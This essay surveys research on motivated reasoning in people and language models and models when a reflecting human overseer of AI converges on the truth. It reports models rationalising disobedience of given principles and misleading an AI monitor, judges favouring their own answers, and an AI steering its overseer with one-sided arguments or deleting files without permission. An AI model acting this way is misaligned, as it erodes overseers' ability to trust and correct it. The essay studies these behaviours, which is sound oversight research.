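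These results concern imitation. A model playing a partisan may be predicting partisans' answers accurately or repeating a stereotype of them, and neither would show that its own judgment is biased. To distinguish imitation from the model's own bias, researchers could have it judge the same evidence without a role, judge it in a partisan role, and predict a partisan's verdict. If its verdict in the role matches the prediction and its verdict without a role does not, the role explains the bias.

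Imitation can still do harm when the model's answer has consequences. If a company tells a judge model to act as a loyal member of its product team, the model's verdict may favor the team's product. The role is at least visible in the instructions, so someone can remove it and ask again.

### Agreement with a suggested answer

Training may also teach a model to agree with people. Mirtaheri and Belkin tested a related tendency in three small models, using multiple-choice questions about algebra, science, common sense and general knowledge. The models answered each question once on its own and again with a hint that favoured one option. The hint attributed that option to an expert, presented it as the model's own earlier answer, or marked it as correct in the question's formatting.

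Mirtaheri and Belkin call a response motivated if the model gives the answer a hint suggests but gives a different answer without the hint. Models most often followed hints presented as their own earlier answers, less often those attributed to experts, and least often those in the formatting. They were least likely to switch to the suggested answer on algebra questions and more likely to do so on common-sense questions, where it is harder to prove an answer wrong.

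The researchers then trained a classifier on the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Before a model had written any reasoning, the classifier could predict fairly well whether the hint would change the model's answer. In those cases, the reasoning may do little more than justify an answer the model was already likely to give.

Some of the switches have a more innocent explanation. An expert's opinion is evidence, so a model that is unsure of an answer should give it weight and can reasonably change its answer. The classifier may partly have detected that uncertainty. Leaving the expert out of the explanation is still misleading, because readers would think the model had reached its verdict independently.

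Mirtaheri and Belkin told the models to reason in every case, so they could not measure whether reasoning made the models more or less likely to follow a hint. Comparing the models' answers with and without reasoning would be the closest test of Motivated System 2 reasoning. An AI overseer that knows what its operator hopes to hear could be in a similar position to a model given a hint.

### Training rewards as a motive

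Howe and Carroll (2025) deliberately trained a tendency into a model and then told the model to act against it, in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small model, with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 answers to every request, and training pushed it toward the highest-scoring answer and away from the lowest.

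Howe and Carroll rewarded one version of the model for complying with harmful requests, and each of the others for recommending one of four things: safe choices, risky choices, immediate payoffs or delayed payoffs. They then gave each version written principles that required the opposite. The version trained to recommend safe choices, for instance, had to favour risk.

As training went on, every version followed the principles less and more often justified not following them. In one chain of thought, the model concluded that writing a racist essay would be good for society because it would anger people, raise awareness and so help combat racism. The same pattern appeared whether training had favoured caution or risk, so the effect does not depend on the trained behaviour being harmful.

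Howe and Carroll borrow Kunda's idea of motivated reasoning, or reasoning toward a desired outcome. They distinguish it from unfaithful reasoning, where the text does not reflect how the model reached its answer. A chain of thought could accurately record reasoning that was biased from the start. They also found that motivated reasoning can mislead an AI system that monitors it.

The measurement has weaknesses. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated how motivated each chain of thought was on a five-point scale. Its rating was within one point of a researcher's in 46 of 50 cases, but both may have been inclined to call reasoning motivated when it led to disobedience. Under the main instructions, most versions also had to say which answer they thought was right before considering the principles, which invites justification after the fact. When Howe and Carroll removed that step, the models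 obeyed more often, but obedience still declined with training in most settings.

Each experiment ran only once, on about 60 test questions, and all the rewards favoured behaviour that the later principles prohibited. Rewards in real training would probably be more mixed. Howe and Carroll did not test whether removing the reasoning would have changed how well the models obeyed the principles. The trained tendency may have determined the answers with or without reasoning, and the chain of thought may only have rationalised them.

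### Favour for a model's own answers

A judge model may have to compare its own answer with another model's. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, studied 11 such judges on mathematics, factual questions and programming, where the right answer can be checked. The judges were not told who had written the answers, and were shown each pair in both orders.

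Models that answered more questions correctly were also better at judging answers, with correlations of .71 to .90 between the two abilities. They also chose their own answers more often, mostly because those answers were better. When only one of two answers to a mathematics problem was correct and the largest Qwen2.5 model preferred its own, that answer was correct about 97 percent of the time.

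The stronger models did worse when they had made a mistake. When it was wrong and the other model was right, the largest Qwen2.5 model still chose its own answer 86 percent of the time in mathematics and 73 percent on factual questions. At first sight, this resembles the claim that better reasoners are better at defending their own side.

But a judge model that reaches 7 as its own answer will mark 7 as correct whoever wrote it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the judge's own inferior answer with an inferior answer from another model. If the judge chose that answer just as often, authorship did not cause its mistake. They repeated four earlier studies and estimate that uncertainty about the questions accounts for an average of 89.6 percent of the apparent self-preference.

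The table gives some of the results for open-ended requests, where three other models decided which answer was better. The last column is the judge's probability of choosing an inferior answer when it is the judge's own, minus that probability when it is another model's.

| Judge model | Probability of choosing its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
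| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 points |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 43.5% | 22.9 points |

The smallest model chose its own inferior answer half the time, the rate expected by chance. Larger Qwen models did so less often, but a larger share of their remaining errors was specific to their own answers. This could mean that more capable models favour themselves more, perhaps because they are better at recognizing their own writing. Or a large model's losing answers may be better than most losing answers, which would make choosing them a smaller mistake. The correction matches answers only by whether they lost, so it can't rule out this second explanation.

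Chen and colleagues had language models judge answers immediately, after a chain of thought, or, for models trained to reason at length, after much longer reasoning. In mathematics and on factual questions, the judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned, and least often when they reasoned at length. Roytburg and colleagues also tested chain of thought, but after applying their correction, they found only limited evidence that it reduces bias.

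The two findings are compatible if reasoning helps a judge notice that an answer is wrong, regardless of who wrote it. The judge then makes fewer mistakes of every kind, including mistakes in its own favour, while any remaining favouritism stays about the same. Reflection had a similar effect when people judged headlines. It clearly improved their ability to tell true headlines from false ones but did not reduce partisan bias.

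*Beyond the Surface* (2025) suggests that reasoning ability does not remove self-preference. It tested two models trained to reason at length, and both rated their own answers higher than the reference judgments did. Their bias was not necessarily smaller than that of ordinary models.

### Where longer reasoning helps a judge

Longer reasoning seems to make models better judges mainly when they can check an answer step by step. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, reasoning reduced harmful self-preference by a larger proportion in mathematics and programming than on factual questions. Reasoning lets a model redo a calculation but doesn't supply facts it never learned, a limit that also applies to people judging headlines.

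The judges that reasoned longest had also received extra training, so some of their advantage may come from that training rather than from the length of their reasoning.

On more open questions, reasoning can entrench a model's first opinion. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measured this with a consequence of Bayes' rule. Suppose someone thinks an event is 70 percent likely and expects that further thought will probably raise her estimate to 80. She should raise it now. A good reasoner's next change of mind should therefore be unpredictable from her current belief:

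Expected change in belief, given the current belief = 0

The Martingale Score is the slope of a line that predicts how much a belief will change, given its current value. A positive score means that high estimates tend to rise relative to low ones. With a score of 0.1, two beliefs that start 60 points apart are on average 6 points further apart after one step of reasoning.

He and colleagues tested six models on forecasts, contested opinions from an online debate forum, and whether a conference should accept a scientific paper. Scores were positive in 51 of 54 set-ups with chain of thought. All three exceptions were paper reviews with instructions to stick to the first view. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for contested opinions. Telling models to think critically made little difference overall.

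In forecasting, set-ups with scores further from zero made worse predictions, and at a score of about 0.04, forecasts were typically worse than answering 50 percent every time. These results count against a harmless explanation for positive scores, in which a model states its first view too cautiously and becomes suitably confident as it reasons. Its changes of view would then be predictable, but its accuracy would improve. He and colleagues did not find the same relation between scores and accuracy for paper reviews, where acceptance decisions are a noisy measure of quality.

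Having two copies of a model debate may help with some questions, but it is a poor substitute for debating someone with different evidence. All 18 debate scores for paper reviews were positive, while none of the 18 for forecasting was distinguishable from zero, and 12 of those were negative.

The models had no obvious stake in the forecasts, so their entrenchment need not involve a motive. It looks more like what Trouche and colleagues found in people solving logic problems, who were lenient toward their own arguments. An AI overseer's first impression may be just as hard to change, especially on questions of interpretation.

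Most of the models in these experiments are small or superseded. DeepSeek R1 is the best known for long reasoning of the six models that He and colleagues tested. It had the lowest scores on contested opinions, at about 0.05, though still clearly above zero. He and colleagues did not study reasoning models systematically, and one example cannot establish whether training a model to reason reduces entrenchment.

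### Norms in place of motives

In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) reverse the comparison and model people as language models. On their theory, a person acts by completing a pattern, as a language model continues a text, in effect answering the question "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" Her culture has taught her what usually comes next, so the theory does not need to assume that she maximizes a reward.

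The theory distinguishes explicit norms from implicit ones. People can state explicit norms, such as "compare the rates before you answer," and consult them while deliberating. They absorb implicit norms, such as how far to stand from someone in conversation, through experience and often cannot put them into words.

Motivated reasoning is then a chain of thought guided by an implicit norm. A partisan reading a table about gun control may find each step of her reasoning sensible, while an unstated sense of what people like her conclude from such tables affects which step comes next. She doesn't have to want the conclusion or gain anything from it. Kahan's explanation, by contrast, starts with what she could lose by disagreeing with her friends.

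The idea also fits the experiment by Howe and Carroll. Training gave their models a tendency that worked like an implicit norm, and the models' reasoning bent the written principles, which were explicit norms, to suit it. The idea fits the persona results too, since a model with a different view of who "a person such as I" is should reach a different conclusion.

This is a model of how motivated reasoning could work, not a measurement of it in people or machines. Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect behaviour, and aim to explain the same facts as reward-based theories with fewer assumptions. Both theories allow for payment to change partisans' answers, so experiments that pay partisans to be accurate can't easily decide between them. Similarities between partisans and language models aren't independent support for Leibo and colleagues' theory either, because it assumes that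 human minds work like language models.

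## When a reflecting overseer would converge on the truth

Christiano's proposal works only if an overseer's opinion gets closer to the truth as he thinks. A simple model shows when further thought would have that effect and when it would make him more wrong. The model is made up for illustration, and nobody has measured its quantities in a real overseer.

### A threshold for biased reflection

Suppose an AI system has misbehaved and its overseer would prefer to believe that it hasn't. At each step of reflection he finds one argument, which favours the truth with probability q and the false conclusion otherwise. He keeps every argument in the system's favour but discards each argument against it with probability s, perhaps by deciding that a witness is unreliable. He then treats the arguments he has kept as if they were all he had found.

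Each argument he keeps shifts the log-odds of his belief by the same amount, w. An average step gives him q(1 − s) arguments for the truth and 1 − q against it, so:

Expected change per step = w[q(1 − s) − (1 − q)] = w(2q − 1 − qs)

His belief moves toward the truth on average only if this is positive, which requires:

s < (2q − 1)/q

With q = 0.6, the threshold is 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33. An overseer who discards less than a third of the unwelcome arguments moves toward the truth on average, and one who discards more moves away from it.

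Suppose he starts out thinking there is a 27 percent chance that the system misbehaved, which is log-odds of about −1, and each argument shifts his log-odds by 0.5. With s = 0.2, the expected change is 0.5 × (0.48 − 0.40) = 0.04 per step. Twenty steps add 0.8, which raises his estimate to about 45 percent. With s = 0.5, his log-odds fall by 0.05 per step, and after twenty steps his estimate is about 12 percent.

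| Share of unwelcome arguments discarded (s) | Expected change per step | Belief in the truth after 20 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.10 | 73% | over 99% |
| 0.2 | +0.04 | 45% | 95% |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | 12% | 0.2% |

These percentages come from the expected log-odds, and individual overseers would vary widely around them. With s = 0.2, after 20 steps about a third would be below 9 percent or above 87 percent.

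Extra time moves an overseer further in the direction he was already going. It makes the second overseer in the table nearly certain of the truth and the third nearly certain of a falsehood.

When the truth is what the overseer wants to believe, the same bias helps him reach it faster, because he discards arguments for the false conclusion. So an overseer may be badly biased even if he has always been right to approve of well-behaved systems.

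On the lazy-reasoning account, extra effort adds steps or raises q, because a careful person finds better arguments. On the motivated account, skill raises s, because a clever person can find fault with almost anything. Both could happen at once. If training raised q from 0.6 to 0.7, the threshold for s would rise from 0.33 to 0.57, so the overseer would still move toward the truth unless he also learned to discard more than 57 percent of the arguments he disliked.

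The economics paper *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) models a similar process, in which a person starts undecided and sometimes misreads evidence against her current belief as evidence for it. A misread argument counts for the wrong side instead of disappearing, so by the arithmetic above the threshold is half as high, at 0.17 for q = 0.6. Rabin and Schrag show that if the bias is severe enough, a misleading first impression can leave her nearly certain of a falsehood despite unlimited evidence, even if she has no wish to believe it.

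### What reflective approval assumes

Relying on reflective approval assumes that the overseer's errors come from haste, that he has no stake in the verdict, that the arguments he encounters are informative, and that he finds out about his mistakes. Christiano's two conditions, ample time and evidence, don't remove any stake he has in the verdict.

In the model, a hasty overseer takes too few steps, and more time can fix this. Having a stake raises s. But an overseer with no stake may still protect his first impression, as Rabin and Schrag's model shows, much as people in the experiments by Trouche and colleagues were lenient toward their own arguments.

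Arguments are informative if q is above 0.5. At 0.5 the threshold is zero, so even a perfectly fair overseer learns nothing on average, and below 0.5 his judgment gets worse. The model also assumes that no argument repeats an earlier one and that he correctly judges how reliable each source is.

Feedback could reveal the overseer's bias. Suppose a colleague with no stake in the outcome reads the same file and lists 12 arguments against the system and 8 for it, while the overseer's notes contain 6 against and 8 for. The overseer has probably discarded about half of the unwelcome arguments. If he then doubles the weight of each unwelcome argument he kept, his expected change per step becomes w(2q − 1), the same as if he had discarded nothing. Without such a comparison, he has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

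### Checking a calculation

An overseer who checks an AI system's arithmetic is likely to benefit from more time. Redoing a line nearly always shows whether it is right, so q might be 0.95. He would then have to discard about 95 percent of the unwelcome results to drift away from the truth, and a sum that doesn't add up is hard to explain away. If he makes a mistake himself, a second attempt will probably reveal it.

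The main danger is selective effort, in which he checks only the results he dislikes.

The advantage shrinks when the work is too long or difficult for the overseer to check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research by Engels and colleagues, who tested oversight methods in four games, including one about backdoors hidden in code. Every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger relative to its overseer.

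### Judging a politically charged answer

When an AI system answers a question about vaccines or immigration, its overseer may already have a strong opinion and may never learn whether he judged the answer correctly. One proposed remedy is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on judges with different prior beliefs. They chose 68 judges from 650 candidates, 34 with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The judges decided whether specific claims about the virus were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Researchers had already checked the claims against scientific articles.

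In 448 sessions, two copies of the language model GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds. They cited sources, and a judge could question them. In another 448 sessions, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for one answer, which was correct about half the time. Judges gave an answer before and after each session.

| Judges and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
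| Mainstream, single adviser | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical, single adviser | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. Rahman and colleagues emphasize that debate had a larger advantage over a single adviser among mainstream judges (15 points) than among sceptics (5 points, which could be due to chance). The advantages differ because the single adviser made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate, and the study does not establish why.

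Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic. The Brier score measures the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after a single adviser. On the usual scale, always answering 50 percent would score 0.25, which is better than judges did with a single adviser.

This is encouraging evidence that people with strong opinions can learn from hearing both sides. It is weaker evidence about s. Mainstream and sceptical judges were about equally accurate at the start, so many of the specific claims may have had little to do with the beliefs that divided them. The debates also contained about twice as many AI messages as the single-adviser sessions, and there was no comparison group of judges who just spent the same time thinking. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from having more information.

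Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found a similar improvement in a later study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They asked people about ten unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects, and arranged for about half of the people to begin with a false general belief about their subject. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

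The result is weaker than it first appears. Judges in the debate condition started below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so part of their gain may be a return toward chance. The percentages imply about 92 judges, so the final figure has a margin of error of about 10 points and is not clearly better than guessing.

Debate also changes the conditions under which a judge reaches the truth. Because both sides speak equally often, the true side can't prevail by making more arguments, so its arguments have to be stronger. If they are 1.5 times as strong as the false ones, the threshold for s is 1 − 1/1.5, or 0.33 again. A judge who discards half of the arguments he dislikes would still drift toward the wrong answer, even in a balanced debate.

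### Judging an AI that argues for its own output

When an AI system defends its own work, it chooses which arguments the overseer sees. If it has misbehaved and gives nine arguments in its own favour for each one against, q is 0.1, and the overseer will move further from the truth by weighing those arguments fairly.

The single-adviser sessions run by Rahman and colleagues show how persuasive such arguments can be. When the adviser wrongly contradicted judges who had begun with the correct answer, 51 percent of them abandoned it. The truth had some advantage, since 75 percent of judges who had begun with the wrong answer changed their minds when the adviser correctly contradicted them. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement frequently triggered resistance, yet judges changed their answer in about 60 percent of the sessions where the adviser disagreed with them.

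Real systems are usually right more than half the time, which creates a different problem. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 106 freelancers 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Participants saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always correct, and then researched each question online for about 20 minutes.

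The AI system's answers were right 75 percent of the time, and the participants' final answers were right 73 to 74 percent of the time. They would have done about as well by accepting every answer without doing any research. The research led them to give the correct answer a higher probability on average, but it made them more confident in the system's answers generally, including the wrong ones.

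In an earlier experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people question GPT-3.5 about similar problems. Half of them first read arguments that a language model had written for both possible answers. These participants were no more accurate overall, but they were more accurate when the system was wrong, a comparison the researchers had not planned. Participants who scored higher on a version of the CRT were no more accurate than others, so a reflective temperament did not seem to protect people from a mistaken AI system.

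An AI system can also produce arguments much faster than a person can examine them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again.

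The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the topics in advance and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a conversation about something unrelated did, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than they did. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54.

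When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI systems to human speed and message length, the systems were no longer more persuasive than people, even debaters who had practised against them. The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims for 75 percent. The difference between those two figures is suggestive at best, because there were only 13 groups.

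The listeners provide more direct evidence, because they barely noticed inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. If an overseer can't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, a long conversation with an AI system gives him many more arguments without raising q, so the system's honesty matters more than how long he thinks.

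An overseer may be harder to persuade than these participants, who had no instructions to look for errors and were not told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The effect also faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later, but that would be little help to an overseer who approves an action on the day he hears the case for it.

The overseer could require the system to keep its case short and have another system argue the opposite. The debaters in the study by Carro and colleagues had at most 100 words per turn. He would still have to check some claims independently, in case both sides rely on the same false information.

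### More time or different judges

On the lazy-reasoning account, the way to improve an overseer's judgment is to give him more time, fewer distractions and reminders to check his first impression. The experiments in which people judged headlines twice support this, as does the calculation example.

The case against it is that more time doesn't correct a strong bias or a one-sided supply of arguments. The participants who researched GPT-4's answers had plenty of time and became more confident in its mistakes. But they saw its answers before they began, so the experiment doesn't show how 20 minutes of research would affect someone who hadn't. Rabin and Schrag reach a similar conclusion in theory. An employer may decide not to reward a biased person for gathering information, even when information is cheap, because the harm from the resulting overconfidence can outweigh the value of the information.

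On the motivated account, the remedy is to change what the overseer stands to gain, or to give the decision to people with no stake in it. Paying people for accuracy reduced partisan bias in their judgments of headlines, but most of the bias remained. An employer can reward accuracy only when someone eventually learns the right answer, and overseers are most needed where nobody knows it. The employer could partly get around this by mixing in test cases with known answers.

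Evidence about incentives in AI oversight is limited. In the experiment with GPT-3.5, telling participants about a possible £6 bonus made no significant difference. But the bonus depended on whether a language model improved by imitating the way they had questioned it, so the bonus did not reward correct answers directly.

The evidence for using independent judges is stronger, at least when they vote. When Carro and colleagues combined people's verdicts after a debate and weighted them by confidence, group accuracy was 65.3 percent, up from 45.8 percent before the debate. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 percent before they talked and 62.2 percent afterwards. They had already heard both sides, so they may have had little to teach one another.

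Voting makes independent judges more accurate only if each is better than chance. If three judges are each right 60 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right 65 percent of the time. If each is right only 41 percent of the time, the majority is right 37 percent of the time. In a technical case, the people with no stake in an AI system may also know little about it, so they may not do better than chance.

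Panel members also need to make different mistakes. Three managers from one company may all want the same system to succeed, and three copies of one language model share its errors and biases. Carro and colleagues gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 opposing beliefs and had them deliberate in panels of three. Outnumbered copies gave up a right answer 26 percent of the time and corrected a wrong one 18 percent of the time. In panels of different models, outnumbered judges gave up a right answer 19 percent of the time and corrected a wrong one 26 percent of the time. Expanding the panels from three judges to seven did not significantly improve the results.

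In the study by Rahman and colleagues, GPT-4o judges given the backgrounds and beliefs of the human participants were right 78.5 percent of the time after debate, compared with 70.1 percent for the humans. But the debaters were also GPT-4o, so a false belief built into the model could have affected both the debaters and the judges. In the 2026 study, debate made GPT-5.2 more accurate, while the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 without an assigned belief fell from 85 to 79 percent, which could be due to chance.

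An employer could compare an overseer's notes with a neutral colleague's to decide which remedy to try. If the overseer records unwelcome arguments about as fully as the colleague does but still makes mistakes, he probably needs more time or better information. If he leaves out many of those arguments, someone else should judge the case.

### Agreement about facts and agreement about values

The debate experiments used questions with a correct answer. Two overseers might agree that an AI system deleted a colleague's files to finish a job on time but disagree about whether it should have, because one cares more about the deadline and the other about permission. The model doesn't apply to that disagreement, because q has no meaning unless one of the conclusions is true.

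*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) describes debates about subjective questions and acknowledges that the researchers could not compute the judges' accuracy. The persuasion experiments have the same limitation. Someone who comes to support a policy may have learned something true about its effects, believed something false, or started to care more about the people it would help. A 13-point change in agreement doesn't show which of these happened.

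Reflective approval depends on both kinds of judgment, because the overseer has to work out what the system did and then decide whether he approves. Better evidence and independent judges can correct his mistakes about what the system did. But when independent judges vote on whether to approve, the result shows what most of them prefer, and the experiments give no reason to expect that longer reflection would make them agree.
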